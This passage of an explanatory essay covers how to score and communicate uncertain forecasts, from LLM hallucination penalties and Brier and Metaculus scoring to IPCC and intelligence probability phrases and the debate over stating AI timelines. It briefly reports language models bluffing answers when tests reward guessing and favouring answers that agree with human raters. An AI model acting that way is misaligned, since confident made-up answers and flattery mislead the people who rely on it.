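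In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models from 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple self-check, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. The table shows the average score per question.

| Model | No penalty | No penalty, self-check | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated, self-check | Penalty of 1, stated | Penalty of 1, stated, self-check |
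|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Under ordinary marking, the self-check lowers every model's score, so a developer who cares about the ranking would leave it out. With a penalty of 1, it raises every score. Most of this change comes from the penalty itself, because the self-check helps whether or not the instructions mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised all four scores without the self-check, so the models did adjust to it.

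The four models didn't adjust enough to the stated penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero without the self-check and would have done better to decline every question. The students given the misleading questions also kept too many wrong answers.

The figures are also weak evidence against the theory. The first score is the share of right answers, and the third is that share minus the share of wrong ones, so readers can calculate from the two how often each model declined. When the instructions mentioned no marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 about a third. Anthropic, which makes Claude, faces the same public tests as Google, so something besides those tests must affect how readily a model declines.

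Another 2026 study points the same way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers let GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, decline questions without giving it a threshold. It declined more often as its confidence fell, and was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77%. That is roughly what a penalty of 3.3 points would call for. (The researchers had first rescaled the model's probabilities to improve their calibration.)

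*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations for hallucination besides the way tests are marked. One is a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, though a model can still avoid false answers by declining the questions it would get wrong. The other is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters prefer responses that agree with them. If that causes part of the problem, better marking on factual tests won't remove that part.

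Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Making up the expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. A model that follows a stated penalty perfectly may still misjudge how harmful a wrong answer would be when no penalty is stated.

### The Brier score

A forecaster can avoid the choice between bluffing and leaving a blank by giving a probability. To mark probabilities, many people use a score that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the *Brier score* in its common form is

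(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the probability the forecaster stated and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

To see why the score rewards honesty, suppose the forecaster's real credence is *p*. By her own lights, the score she should expect from stating *f* is

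*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The probability she states doesn't affect the first part, *p*(1 − *p*). The second part is zero if she states her real credence and positive otherwise. A scoring rule is called *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real credence.

Many natural-looking scoring rules aren't proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, from a website where the public forecasts future events, gives an example in which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she is forecasting a six on a fair die and honestly says 17%, she averages 0.72, but if she says 5% she averages 0.80, so she scores better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest answer averages 0.139 and 5% averages 0.153.

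Metaculus bases its own scores on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes people much more for being nearly certain and wrong. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong. Under the Brier score, the same change adds less than 0.02 to the penalty for being wrong.

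### Choosing easy questions

Under a proper score, a forecaster gets her best expected score on each question she answers by reporting the probability she believes. Her average still isn't comparable with that of someone who answered different questions, because scores also depend on how predictable the questions are. Even if she reports the true probability *p*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is worst when *p* is 0.5.

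Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers ten questions, all at 95%. Her expected score is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. A second forecaster answers the same ten questions at 95% and ten harder ones at 60%. His expected score on each harder question is 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24, so his average over all twenty is about 0.144. His score looks three times as bad, although both forecasters are equally honest and well calibrated, and he has given people information about ten questions that she skipped. His forecasts on those ten were also better than saying 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

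Choosing questions can even hide bad forecasting. A third forecaster might answer only the ten easy questions and say 65% each time, though the events happen 95% of the time. She is badly calibrated, but her expected score is 0.0475 + 0.30², or 0.1375, which beats that of the man who answered all twenty honestly.

Forecasters can get better scores by answering easier questions, even if they aren't trying to game the score. A weather forecaster in a desert town will have a better Brier score than an equally skilled one in Manchester, because the desert's weather is easier to predict. A forecaster's average therefore means little until we know which questions he answered, who chose them and how well other people did on the same ones.

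### What a blank costs on Metaculus

Metaculus deals with this in its tournaments by comparing forecasters on the same questions. A forecaster's *Peer score* on a question is the average difference between her logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If everyone else says 50% and she says 60%, she gets about +18 if the event happens and −22 if it doesn't. If 60% is the right probability, she gains 2 points on average, so answering the kind of question that worsened the honest forecaster's Brier score now raises her score slightly. If everyone says 95% on an easy question, they all get zero.

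She also scores zero on a question she doesn't forecast. Answering therefore helps her only if she expects to do better than the others, regardless of how sure she is of the event. This fits the view of the readers who took "I don't know" to mean "I know nothing that would improve your estimate". Someone in that position neither gains nor loses by giving the same forecast as everyone else.

Tournament rank depends on the weighted sum of Peer scores, so people can't protect a good average by stopping early. Prize money depends on the square of that sum. If two forecasters both gain 5 points per question, but one answers ten questions and the other twenty, their totals are 50 and 100 and the second wins four times as much. Scores also build up over the life of a question and count as zero before someone's first forecast, so forecasters benefit from starting early. The combined forecast of all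 users beats most individuals, so tournaments hide it at first on many questions to stop people copying it.

Until March 2024, Metaculus penalized unanswered questions more directly. Its prize formula multiplied a measure of accuracy by *coverage*, the share of the questions, and of their duration, for which a person had an active forecast. Someone who answered half the questions as soon as they opened had a coverage of 50%, which halved her result.

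The site also keeps a leaderboard, outside its tournaments, that compares people with chance and adds up their scores. On a yes-or-no question, a calibrated forecaster expects about 71 points from a 95% forecast and 3 from a 60% one. The ten harder questions would raise an honest forecaster's expected total from about 714 to 743. Answering them no longer hurts her score, but a rival could overtake her by finding one more easy question. Metaculus also wanted to reward people who study a few questions closely. It first tried ranking them by their average Peer score, which it later called naive. Somebody could rank highly by making one lucky forecast and then stopping.

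### What a blank hides

An examiner can't tell from a blank whether a student had no idea or had the right answer but didn't trust it. Koriat and Goldsmith also made their students answer every question, which showed that those who had to recall answers had withheld about five correct ones each. *No Special K!* (2007) describes experiments with questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and a penalty of either a quarter of a point or 4 points for each wrong answer. The experimenter also asked people for a best guess at every question they had left blank, and could then measure how well they had chosen what to omit.

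Public forecasters seldom face that second request. Someone who declines every hard question may be right to do so because he has no basis for an answer, as DeepSeek-V3 should have done with the birthday. He may also have poor judgement that nobody can detect, which is why some people complain that Yudkowsky has no scored record. Refusals alone don't show whether a forecaster had good reason to decline, or whether his judgement is poor or excellent.

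He could settle the matter without influencing anyone by giving his probabilities to a third party, who would keep them sealed until the outcomes were known. Somebody else would have to choose the questions, because otherwise he could pick easy ones.

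## How to state an estimate that rests on little

A forecast of "50%" does not show whether the forecaster studied the question for a year or for a minute. The Brier score is the same in both cases, but anyone deciding whether to act on the forecast or look for more evidence needs to know how much study went into it.

### Keynes and the weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the argument for it. Relevant new evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, because it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Speaking loosely, he said that the probability measures the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and the weight measures their sum.

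Keynes compared two urns, much like the pair Ellsberg later used. One holds equal numbers of white and black balls, and the other holds an unknown mix, with no reason to expect one colour more than the other. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the first.

More evidence can widen the range of an estimate. Suppose a doctor expects a patient to live for four to eight months. A biopsy then shows that he has one of two cancers and will live either about two months or about five years, so she has to widen her range.

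Keynes was unsure whether the weight of an argument had much practical importance. He thought people could seldom compare the weights of two arguments unless one rested on all the evidence behind the other and more. He also saw no clear principle for deciding how much evidence to collect before acting.

### Two people who both say 50%

That principle comes from the value of information, which depends on weight. Suppose Anna and Ben are about to toss a drawing pin, which can land point up or on its side. Anna has never seen anyone toss one, and thinks every long-run rate of landing point up, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. Ben started with the same view, but has since watched 98 tosses, and 49 landed point up.

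Statisticians describe such opinions with a *Beta distribution*. Let *θ* be the long-run share of tosses that land point up. Beta(*a*, *b*) gives each value of *θ* a probability density proportional to

*θ*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *θ*)^(*b* − 1),

and the chance that the next toss lands point up is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each toss that lands point up adds 1 to *a*, and each of the others adds 1 to *b*. Anna's opinion is Beta(1, 1), which is flat. Ben's is Beta(50, 50), which has a tall peak in the middle. Both of them give the next toss a 50% chance. Then the pin lands point up three times in a row:

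- Anna moves to (1 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 4/5, or 80%.
- Ben moves to (50 + 3)/(100 + 3) = 53/103, or about 51.5%.

The *resilience* of a credence is how little it would change in response to new evidence. Before the three tosses, Ben and Anna both had a credence of 50%, but only Ben's was resilient.

They should still have accepted the same odds on the first toss. The difference matters when they can watch before they bet. Suppose a bet on "point up" costs £60 and pays £100. Both put the chance at 50%, so both refuse it. If they may watch three tosses first, Anna will take the bet if all three land point up, because she then expects to gain £20. With her flat opinion, the chance of that is one in four, so watching is worth £5 to her. Ben will refuse the bet whatever he sees, so watching is worth nothing to him.

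An estimate's resilience depends on which new evidence is considered. Ben's 50% would change at once if he learned that somebody had swapped the pin. Most forecasts concern events that happen only once, so there are no tosses to count and the forecaster has to name the evidence that could change her estimate. For example, the archivist could say that the risk of a flood is 15%, but that a survey would change this to 28% or 2%, with equal probability. These results average 15%, as they should, because if she expected the survey to raise her estimate on average, she ought to have raised it already.

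### When "50%" means "no idea"

Some people say 50% without meaning a probability. Surveys that asked about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had produced suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. In two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) found that this excess appeared when people could write in any number and vanished when they chose from a scale that showed the possible answers. They concluded that some people write "50" for "fifty-fifty", to say that they have no idea.

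Writing "50" to mean "I don't know" can badly distort an average. If 80 people put a risk at 5% and 20 others write "50" this way, the average answer is 14%. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) warns that such answers are a problem for anyone who relies on the numbers. An answer of 50% isn't a sensible default even for the chance of dying of a disease you know nothing about, because most people don't die of any given disease.

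Anyone who hears "fifty-fifty" from a colleague can ask whether it is a good estimate or whether the colleague doesn't know the chances. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people this question after they gave their chances of living or dying in the next ten years.

### A precise number with its resilience

People who know that an estimate is shaky often blur it, so that 12% becomes "roughly 10%" or "pretty unlikely". Gregory Lewis argued against this in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020). The listener loses part of the estimate and still can't tell how shaky it is, since someone who says "roughly 10%" may or may not think 30% is plausible. Lewis recommends giving the best estimate without rounding it and saying separately how much it might change.

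For a measurable quantity, he would add a range. He might estimate Alice's height at 165 cm and say he is 95% sure that it is between 130 and 190 cm. This is harder with a probability, because no later measurement will show what the right probability was. So he compares his estimate with a better one that he or someone else might make. He might give a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, and add that he would expect another five hours' work to move his estimate by 6 percentage points, up or down. Or he might say he is 95% sure that a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, would give a median estimate between 0 and 45%.

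Lewis also worried that rounding would cause errors in later calculations. If he rounds 12% to 10% and someone multiplies it by the number of lives that famine relief would save, the answer is a sixth too low. He wrote that rounding percentages to the nearest 10% throws away half the information. A reader doubted this, since hearing "about 20%" tells you most of what hearing "23%" would. Lewis was right in the technical sense, because choosing among 100 values takes about 6.6 bits and choosing among 10 takes 3.3. But he agreed that the first digit is much more useful than the second.

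### How much accuracy rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman and colleagues recount this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, which tests how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are made less precise.

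The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments run for an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into steps, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its step, and recalculated the Brier scores. They tried the seven steps that American intelligence agencies use for phrases such as "likely", three steps for low, moderate and high confidence, and two steps for reports in which analysts write only "we judge" that something is true. The table shows how much worse the scores became on the median question.

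| Forecasters | Seven official steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters, who were the top 2% in each year, had even larger average losses, at 236% when forecasts were rounded to three steps. This figure exaggerates the damage because their scores were often close to zero. If someone says 98% and the event happens, rounding her forecast to 83% multiplies her score by about 70 but adds less than 0.03 to it.

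Two or three steps are therefore too few for almost anyone, but the ordinary forecaster loses very little accuracy with seven. Lewis thought that even the smallest losses were probably real, and that failing to detect a loss from mild rounding doesn't show that there is none. The calculation also understates the loss from using phrases, because it assumes that every reader will take "likely" as exactly the midpoint of its range. It doesn't count misreadings like Kennedy's of "a fair chance".

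Education and skill with numbers were weak predictors of who gained from precision once the researchers accounted for overall forecasting skill. Practice and an hour of training in probability were better predictors.

Rounding made forecasts less accurate, with one exception. When the researchers rounded all forecasters' estimates to seven equal steps, the most extreme forecasts, those within about 14 points of 0 or 100%, became slightly more accurate on the median question. Many of these forecasters had been too confident, and rounding happened to make their forecasts less extreme. The superforecasters' extreme forecasts did not improve in this way.

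People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The losses from rounding were much the same for shorter and longer forecasts within the tournament, but Friedman and colleagues note that their data don't cover forecasts over several years. There are reasons to expect precision to help less on questions decades away. Extra digits help only if they contain information, and the untrained forecasters lost less from rounding than the trained ones because their numbers contained less information. The volunteers also answered many questions and soon found out how they had done, which nobody can do with forecasts for 2060. If long-range forecasters are overconfident, rounding might sometimes help them, as it did with the extreme forecasts.

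Rounding is probably seldom the main problem when evidence is thin. If the right probability is 12%, saying 10% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, while being wrong by 20 points adds 0.04, a hundred times as much. A forecaster with little evidence may as well keep the 12%, since rounding it gains her nothing on average unless she is overconfident. But it helps her listener more to know that she could easily be off by 20 points.

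### Objections to Lewis's proposal

Readers of Lewis's post worried about how the public would take precise estimates. One imagined telling a man in a pub that the chance of a famine in Sudan was 12.4%, and being taken for an expert. Lewis replied that a listener who will fix on any number he hears might as well hear the more accurate one, and that saying "roughly 12%" might help. Neither had evidence, but Zhang and Schwarz found that people put more trust in estimates given in finer units, which supports the reader's worry when the speaker gives only the number. They didn't test what happens when the speaker also says how much the estimate might change.

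A statement of resilience is itself a guess, and someone who is well calibrated about elections may be bad at predicting how much her own mind will change. Lewis suggested keeping a record, which is easy enough for a person who sometimes does the extra five hours' work and can compare how much her estimate changed with what she expected.

How resilient an estimate is also depends on which extra evidence the speaker has in mind, such as an afternoon's reading, next year's news or the opinion of a better forecaster. An estimate about 2060 could stay the same after an afternoon's reading and still change a lot over the next ten years, so "not very resilient" is too vague to be of much use.

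Some readers preferred a range of probabilities, such as "30–50%", which is quicker to say, but they disagreed about what it meant. One meant that he was 80% sure his credence would end up in that range after more thought. Another thought that no exact probability was justified, a view Elga argued against with his example of the bag of toothpaste and jellyfish. Anyone who gives a range of probabilities therefore needs to say what it means. Ranges of dates are clearer, and a broad one like Toby Ord's for AI timelines already shows much of the forecaster's uncertainty.

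### When the climate panel withholds a number

In its 2010 *Guidance Note for Lead Authors*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, asks authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into a level of *confidence*, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. *Likelihood* has a separate scale, with phrases that stand for ranges of probability.

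How much a forecaster may say depends on how much they know. If they don't understand a process well or nobody can measure it, they should describe only the evidence and agreement, without giving a confidence level. If they know the direction of a change or its rough size, they may give a confidence level. If they can give a range, they should attach a likelihood to it where possible. If they can work out a probability for an event, they should give a likelihood, but their confidence should then be high or very high.

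Withholding a probability when the evidence is weak protects readers from poorly supported numbers, but it can leave planners without an estimate when they most need one. In its 2021 report, the IPCC wrote that with very high emissions, a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out, because scientists understand ice sheets so poorly. It assigned this "low confidence" and no probability. A port authority choosing the height of a sea wall must still decide whether the chance is nearer 1% or 10%. Readers might also mistake "low confidence" for "unlikely", although it describes the state of the evidence.

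### When intelligence analysts may not

Under *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), American intelligence analysts who make a major judgment should explain how likely the event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Their confidence may depend on their logic, the amount and quality of their sources, and how well they understand the subject. They should also name the gaps in their information and, where appropriate, signs that would change the judgment.

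The directive has no rule like the IPCC's for withholding a likelihood when the evidence is poor. It states that analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Kent likewise rejected the temptation to make no estimate about the missiles in Cuba.

The two organisations also give different meanings to the same words.

| IPCC phrase | Probability | Directive 203 phrase | Probability |
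|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An intelligence analyst calls a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist calls it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", whereas the intelligence directive's ranges share only their endpoints.

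The different rules for withholding a number suit different readers. The IPCC writes for governments worldwide, which face thousands of decisions it can't foresee, and a weak number could be used in any of them. An intelligence analyst usually writes for someone with a particular decision to make. That reader will rely on some probability anyway, so it is better to give him the analyst's, with a warning about the evidence, than to let him make up his own.

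### Do readers understand the difference?

The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers had been mixing them up. According to NIU (2024), a paper that the National Intelligence University wrote around 2019 and the government released five years later, the 2007 version of the directive asked for confidence levels without defining them. Agencies then used different criteria, "moderate" seemed to become the default, and senior officials complained that they couldn't tell what the levels meant. The 2015 version required confidence and likelihood to be in separate sentences, but NIU found that the confusion continued, and discussed whether to improve confidence levels, replace them or leave them alone.

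According to Friedman and colleagues, the key judgments in a report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election used none of the directive's phrases for likelihood. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely this was or about how good the evidence was.

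Probability and confidence are also not fully independent. NIU gives the example of analysts who say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this judgment. That makes no sense, because they would need strong evidence to be almost certain. In the middle of the scale, confidence can vary independently of probability, as it did with Anna and Ben.

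Readers also misjudge phrases for likelihood. They tend to take the IPCC's "very likely", which means at least 90%, as something like 65% to 75%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested a scale of phrases with fixed numerical ranges on 1,202 people, using words, numbers or both. People's understanding matched the scale better when they saw numbers than when they saw only words, and adding words to the numbers gave no further benefit. Numbers also led to fewer of the doubtful answers at 50%. This is a good reason to print the number, though it doesn't help with confidence levels, which have no numbers.

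In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried something close to Lewis's proposal. Analysts gave a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter for their confidence in the sources. The agency later dropped the experiment.

Neither system has changed much lately. The IPCC revised or clarified its guidance before each of three earlier assessments but kept the 2010 version for its sixth. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes complaints that authors had applied the guidance inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* records a further approval of the directive in June 2023. The recent amendments deal with annual training and the official who hears complaints about biased analysis, and don't change the table of phrases.

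### One estimate, written twice

Suppose a town council asks an engineer about an old concrete footbridge. In March it will vote on whether to start saving for a replacement. She could write:

> The footbridge probably has about ten years left.

One councillor may read this as a promise that the bridge will last until 2036, and another as a warning that it might not. Neither can tell whether she has tested the concrete or walked across it once. She could write instead:

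> There is about a 30% chance that we will have to close the footbridge by the end of 2031. My median for the closing date is 2038, and my 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2060. I base this on one visual inspection and the records of four similar bridges. I have not seen the steel inside the concrete. Drilling out a sample would show whether the steel is rusting, but we can't have the results before June. If it is rusting, I would raise the 30% to about 60%, and if it isn't, lower it to about 10%. These figures are for the March vote on the replacement fund and don't show whether the bridge is safe to use today.

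The councillors can check part of this themselves. The two possible results average 30% only if the engineer thinks there is a 40% chance of rust, since 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. If she told them that rust was 70% likely, the results would average 45% instead of 30%, and they could ask her which figure was wrong.

Suppose the fund is worth starting if the chance of closure by 2031 is above 20%. The councillors should start it in March, but also order the sample, because a result of 10% would let them stop paying in June.

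The second version is too long for a headline, so the local newspaper will probably shorten it. The engineer can write a short version herself first: "About a 30% chance of closure by the end of 2031, but a test due in June could raise that to 60% or lower it to 10%."

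## Whether people should state AI timelines

The engineer wrote her estimate for a council that was about to vote. AI timelines, by contrast, often come up at parties and in interviews when nobody present has a decision to make. But students, funders, researchers and legislators face choices that might depend on when powerful AI arrives.

### Which decisions need a date

Suppose a student has to choose, by an application deadline, between a five-year doctorate and a job in which she could do useful work at once. Nothing she could learn before the deadline will settle when transformative AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that it will arrive within five years. A commenter on his essay gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in that time, which is a different milestone but might upset her plans just as much.

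If the doctorate is worth nothing once AI has arrived, it keeps 80% of its value on Ord's estimate and 50% on the commenter's. If it would otherwise be worth three times as much as the job, she should choose it on either estimate. At 1.5 times, it is better than the job on Ord's estimate (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2) but not on the commenter's (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). So her choice depends on which estimate she believes only if the doctorate would otherwise be worth between 1.25 and 2 times as much as the job.

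Funders can often manage with a rough estimate too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the research on AI safety, made AI a priority in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw that work, wrote then that he put the chance of AGI before 2036 above 10%, and that the foundation would otherwise have given AI a lower priority. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he said that anything from 10% to 50% had seemed enough to justify urgent action. He compared himself to a trader who has to decide whether to buy a share and hedges the other risks instead of forecasting every price it might reach.

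Karnofsky also thought that people with the shortest timelines had often given him bad advice. They wanted the foundation to spend money faster and to put more into technical research and less into policy. He believed this would have been a mistake in many cases even if they were right about the date.

A safety researcher in the same discussion wrote that nobody knows when AGI will come, and that the date matters little for technical work, beyond the fact that it "could be soon". Most researchers prefer to prepare for early AI anyway, because they expect to have more influence if it comes early. This is reasonable for someone choosing between two one-year projects. But a theory that needs fifteen years of work is worth starting only if AI has a fair chance of taking longer than that.

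Some laws, such as a requirement that companies assess the risks of their systems, would be useful whenever transformative AI arrives, but others depend on timing. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which could keep China behind if transformative AI comes within a few years. Ord points out that if it comes in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead. He says the officials who drafted the controls considered this but had shorter timelines in mind. They needed some estimate, and waiting for a better one would have meant losing the benefit of acting early.

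By the four-question test, many of these decisions need an estimate now. They depend on whether the chance of AI within some period is above a threshold, and few of them would change if somebody's median moved from 2036 to 2038.

### The case against naming years

In December 2021, Yudkowsky published a long critique of a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He called naming particular years "cognitively harmful". He had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the probabilities would be worse than the intuitions. He also said that thinking about timelines had been bad for his mental health, and that other people might cope less well.

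One reader explained this view with a game of Russian roulette. Every Thanksgiving you have to put a revolver to your head and pull the trigger, and the number of bullets depends on how far technology has advanced. You can spend your time estimating the year of your death or looking for a way out of the game. The reader thought the estimate was almost useless, but admitted that an escape plan might depend on it. For example, a tunnel that takes ten years to dig is a poor plan if the revolver will probably be full in three years.

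Yudkowsky makes similar objections to *p(doom)*, a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints a thread in which he says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading timelines, and they then started trading p(doom). He thinks people use both like astrological signs. He adds that people with the same number may have very different reasons for it, that most of them have no training in calibration, and that the risk depends on what people do about it.

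Most of this applies to dates as well. If governments paused AI development, AGI would come later, so a forecast that ignores policy is incomplete. Two people with a median of 2035 may disagree about nearly everything else. If one expects steady progress and the other expects a sudden breakthrough after years of stagnation, a year without progress should make only the first doubt their forecast. But a forecaster can deal with these problems by giving her reasons and assumptions along with the number, as the engineer did.

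Yudkowsky's fear that numbers would make his thinking worse is harder to judge. The experiment with national security officials only partly supports it. A commenter on the p(doom) post said they had never seen Yudkowsky defend the claim at length. They thought numbers had an obvious advantage, because people can check whether several of them are consistent with each other.

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda has a narrower objection. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he declined because he wasn't very confident in his answer and thought that asking for such numbers off the cuff suggests they matter more than they do. His lack of confidence alone isn't a good reason to refuse, since he could have given a number and said how easily it might change. The second reason is better because an interviewer's audience is large, has no shared decision to make, and may remember the number without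 the warning.

### Do better timelines change what people do?

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that research on timelines had already done most of the good it could. Surveys, books and official reports had made it respectable to take AGI seriously, and anyone they hadn't persuaded was unlikely to respond to another survey. He thought dates would matter if the choice were between AGI in one year and AGI in a hundred, but most of the work ahead, such as assessing risks, training competent officials and improving cooperation between companies, was worth doing as fast as possible on any reasonable timeline.

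He also gave an example from his own job. He and some colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but it didn't help them prepare much. They still had to study each system when it arrived, because they couldn't foresee some of the risks, and they had to persuade people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. So even a correct forecast can have a low value of information if people can't do much with it in advance.

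Brundage asked for counterexamples, and a reader offered one. Suppose a project would help only if AGI came within ten years. If the probability of that doubled, it would be worth spending twice as much for the same result, which could decide whether a foundation funded the project. Brundage agreed that this was an exception and said he would mention it if he rewrote the essay.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, made the argument more forcefully in 2025. She thinks that anyone whose plans change with every new forecast has chosen a fragile plan. She had seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They treated the median as a deadline and ignored both the good they could do before it and the chance that AI would come later. Elmore thought they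 would have been better off knowing roughly 90% less of the discussion.

This is a real harm, though she gives no figures for how common it is. The people she describes misused the forecasts, and they could avoid that mistake by planning for the full range of dates instead of the median. Her own position also relies on a rough timeline. She wrote that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was "too high and too close". Someone sure that dangerous AI was a century away would have little reason to join her campaign.

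A commenter replied to Elmore that most people in government don't share this belief, and that forecasts based on evidence had already persuaded some of them to pay attention. Elmore doubted that timelines were a good way to persuade anyone, because they cause panic and invite people to quibble about dates. The two disagree mainly about how audiences react, which somebody could test.

### What Cotra's report estimated

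Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called *biological anchors*, tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. She defined transformative AI as AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Training takes an enormous number of calculations. In her model, this number falls as methods improve, and the number a developer can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The forecast date is the year the two numbers meet.

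Nobody knew how many calculations a transformative model would need, so she took several estimates from biology and from existing AI systems. One starts from the computation that a human brain does while growing up. Others start from the size of the human genome or from all the computation in the evolution of life. If *R* is the number needed with the methods of 2020, and improved methods halve it every *h* years, the number needed in year *t* is

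*R* / 2^((*t* − 2020)/*h*),

until no further improvement is possible. Cotra set *h* between 2 and 3.5 years for most of the estimates.

Her median for *R* was about 10²⁸ calculations in the estimate based on a human lifetime, and about 10³⁸ in one of the estimates based on neural networks. The second figure is ten billion times the first, or about 2³³ times. If the gap between what a developer needs and what it can afford halved every year, using the higher figure instead of the lower one would delay the forecast by about 33 years. So the result depends heavily on how much weight each estimate gets.

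When Cotra combined them, the model gave about a 10% chance that a developer could afford the training by 2032, 50% by 2053 and 78% by 2100. Her own median for transformative AI was 2050, and she gave it about a 15% chance of arriving before 2036.

Open Philanthropy had very little information when it had to decide how much to spend on AI. The researcher who thought that dates matter little for technical work still defended the report's way of predicting timelines as bad, but better than any other that people had tried. Yudkowsky objected mainly that engineers don't build things the way evolution does, so knowing how much computation a brain uses doesn't help much in estimating what an AI will need. The researcher replied that similar comparisons between natural and artificial devices had roughly worked in a few cases where the answer was known, but admitted that the evidence for this was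 limited.

That led to an argument about how far a weak method should change anyone's mind. Another commenter pointed out that people can find a far-fetched argument for almost any date, so the existence of one for 2050 is little evidence for 2050. Under Bayes' rule, you multiply the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives AGI in the 2050s a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If Cotra's argument is only 1.1 times as likely to turn up when AGI really is coming in the 2050s, their estimate rises to about 22%. If it is three times as likely, their estimate rises to 43%. The researcher thought the report should change people's minds more than slightly, partly because their opinions were so vague to begin with.

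Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people start with an intuition and look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this, but said working with the model had changed his own intuitions. If he is right, the report was more useful for finding out which assumptions people disagreed about than as evidence for 2050.

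### Criticising a forecast without making one

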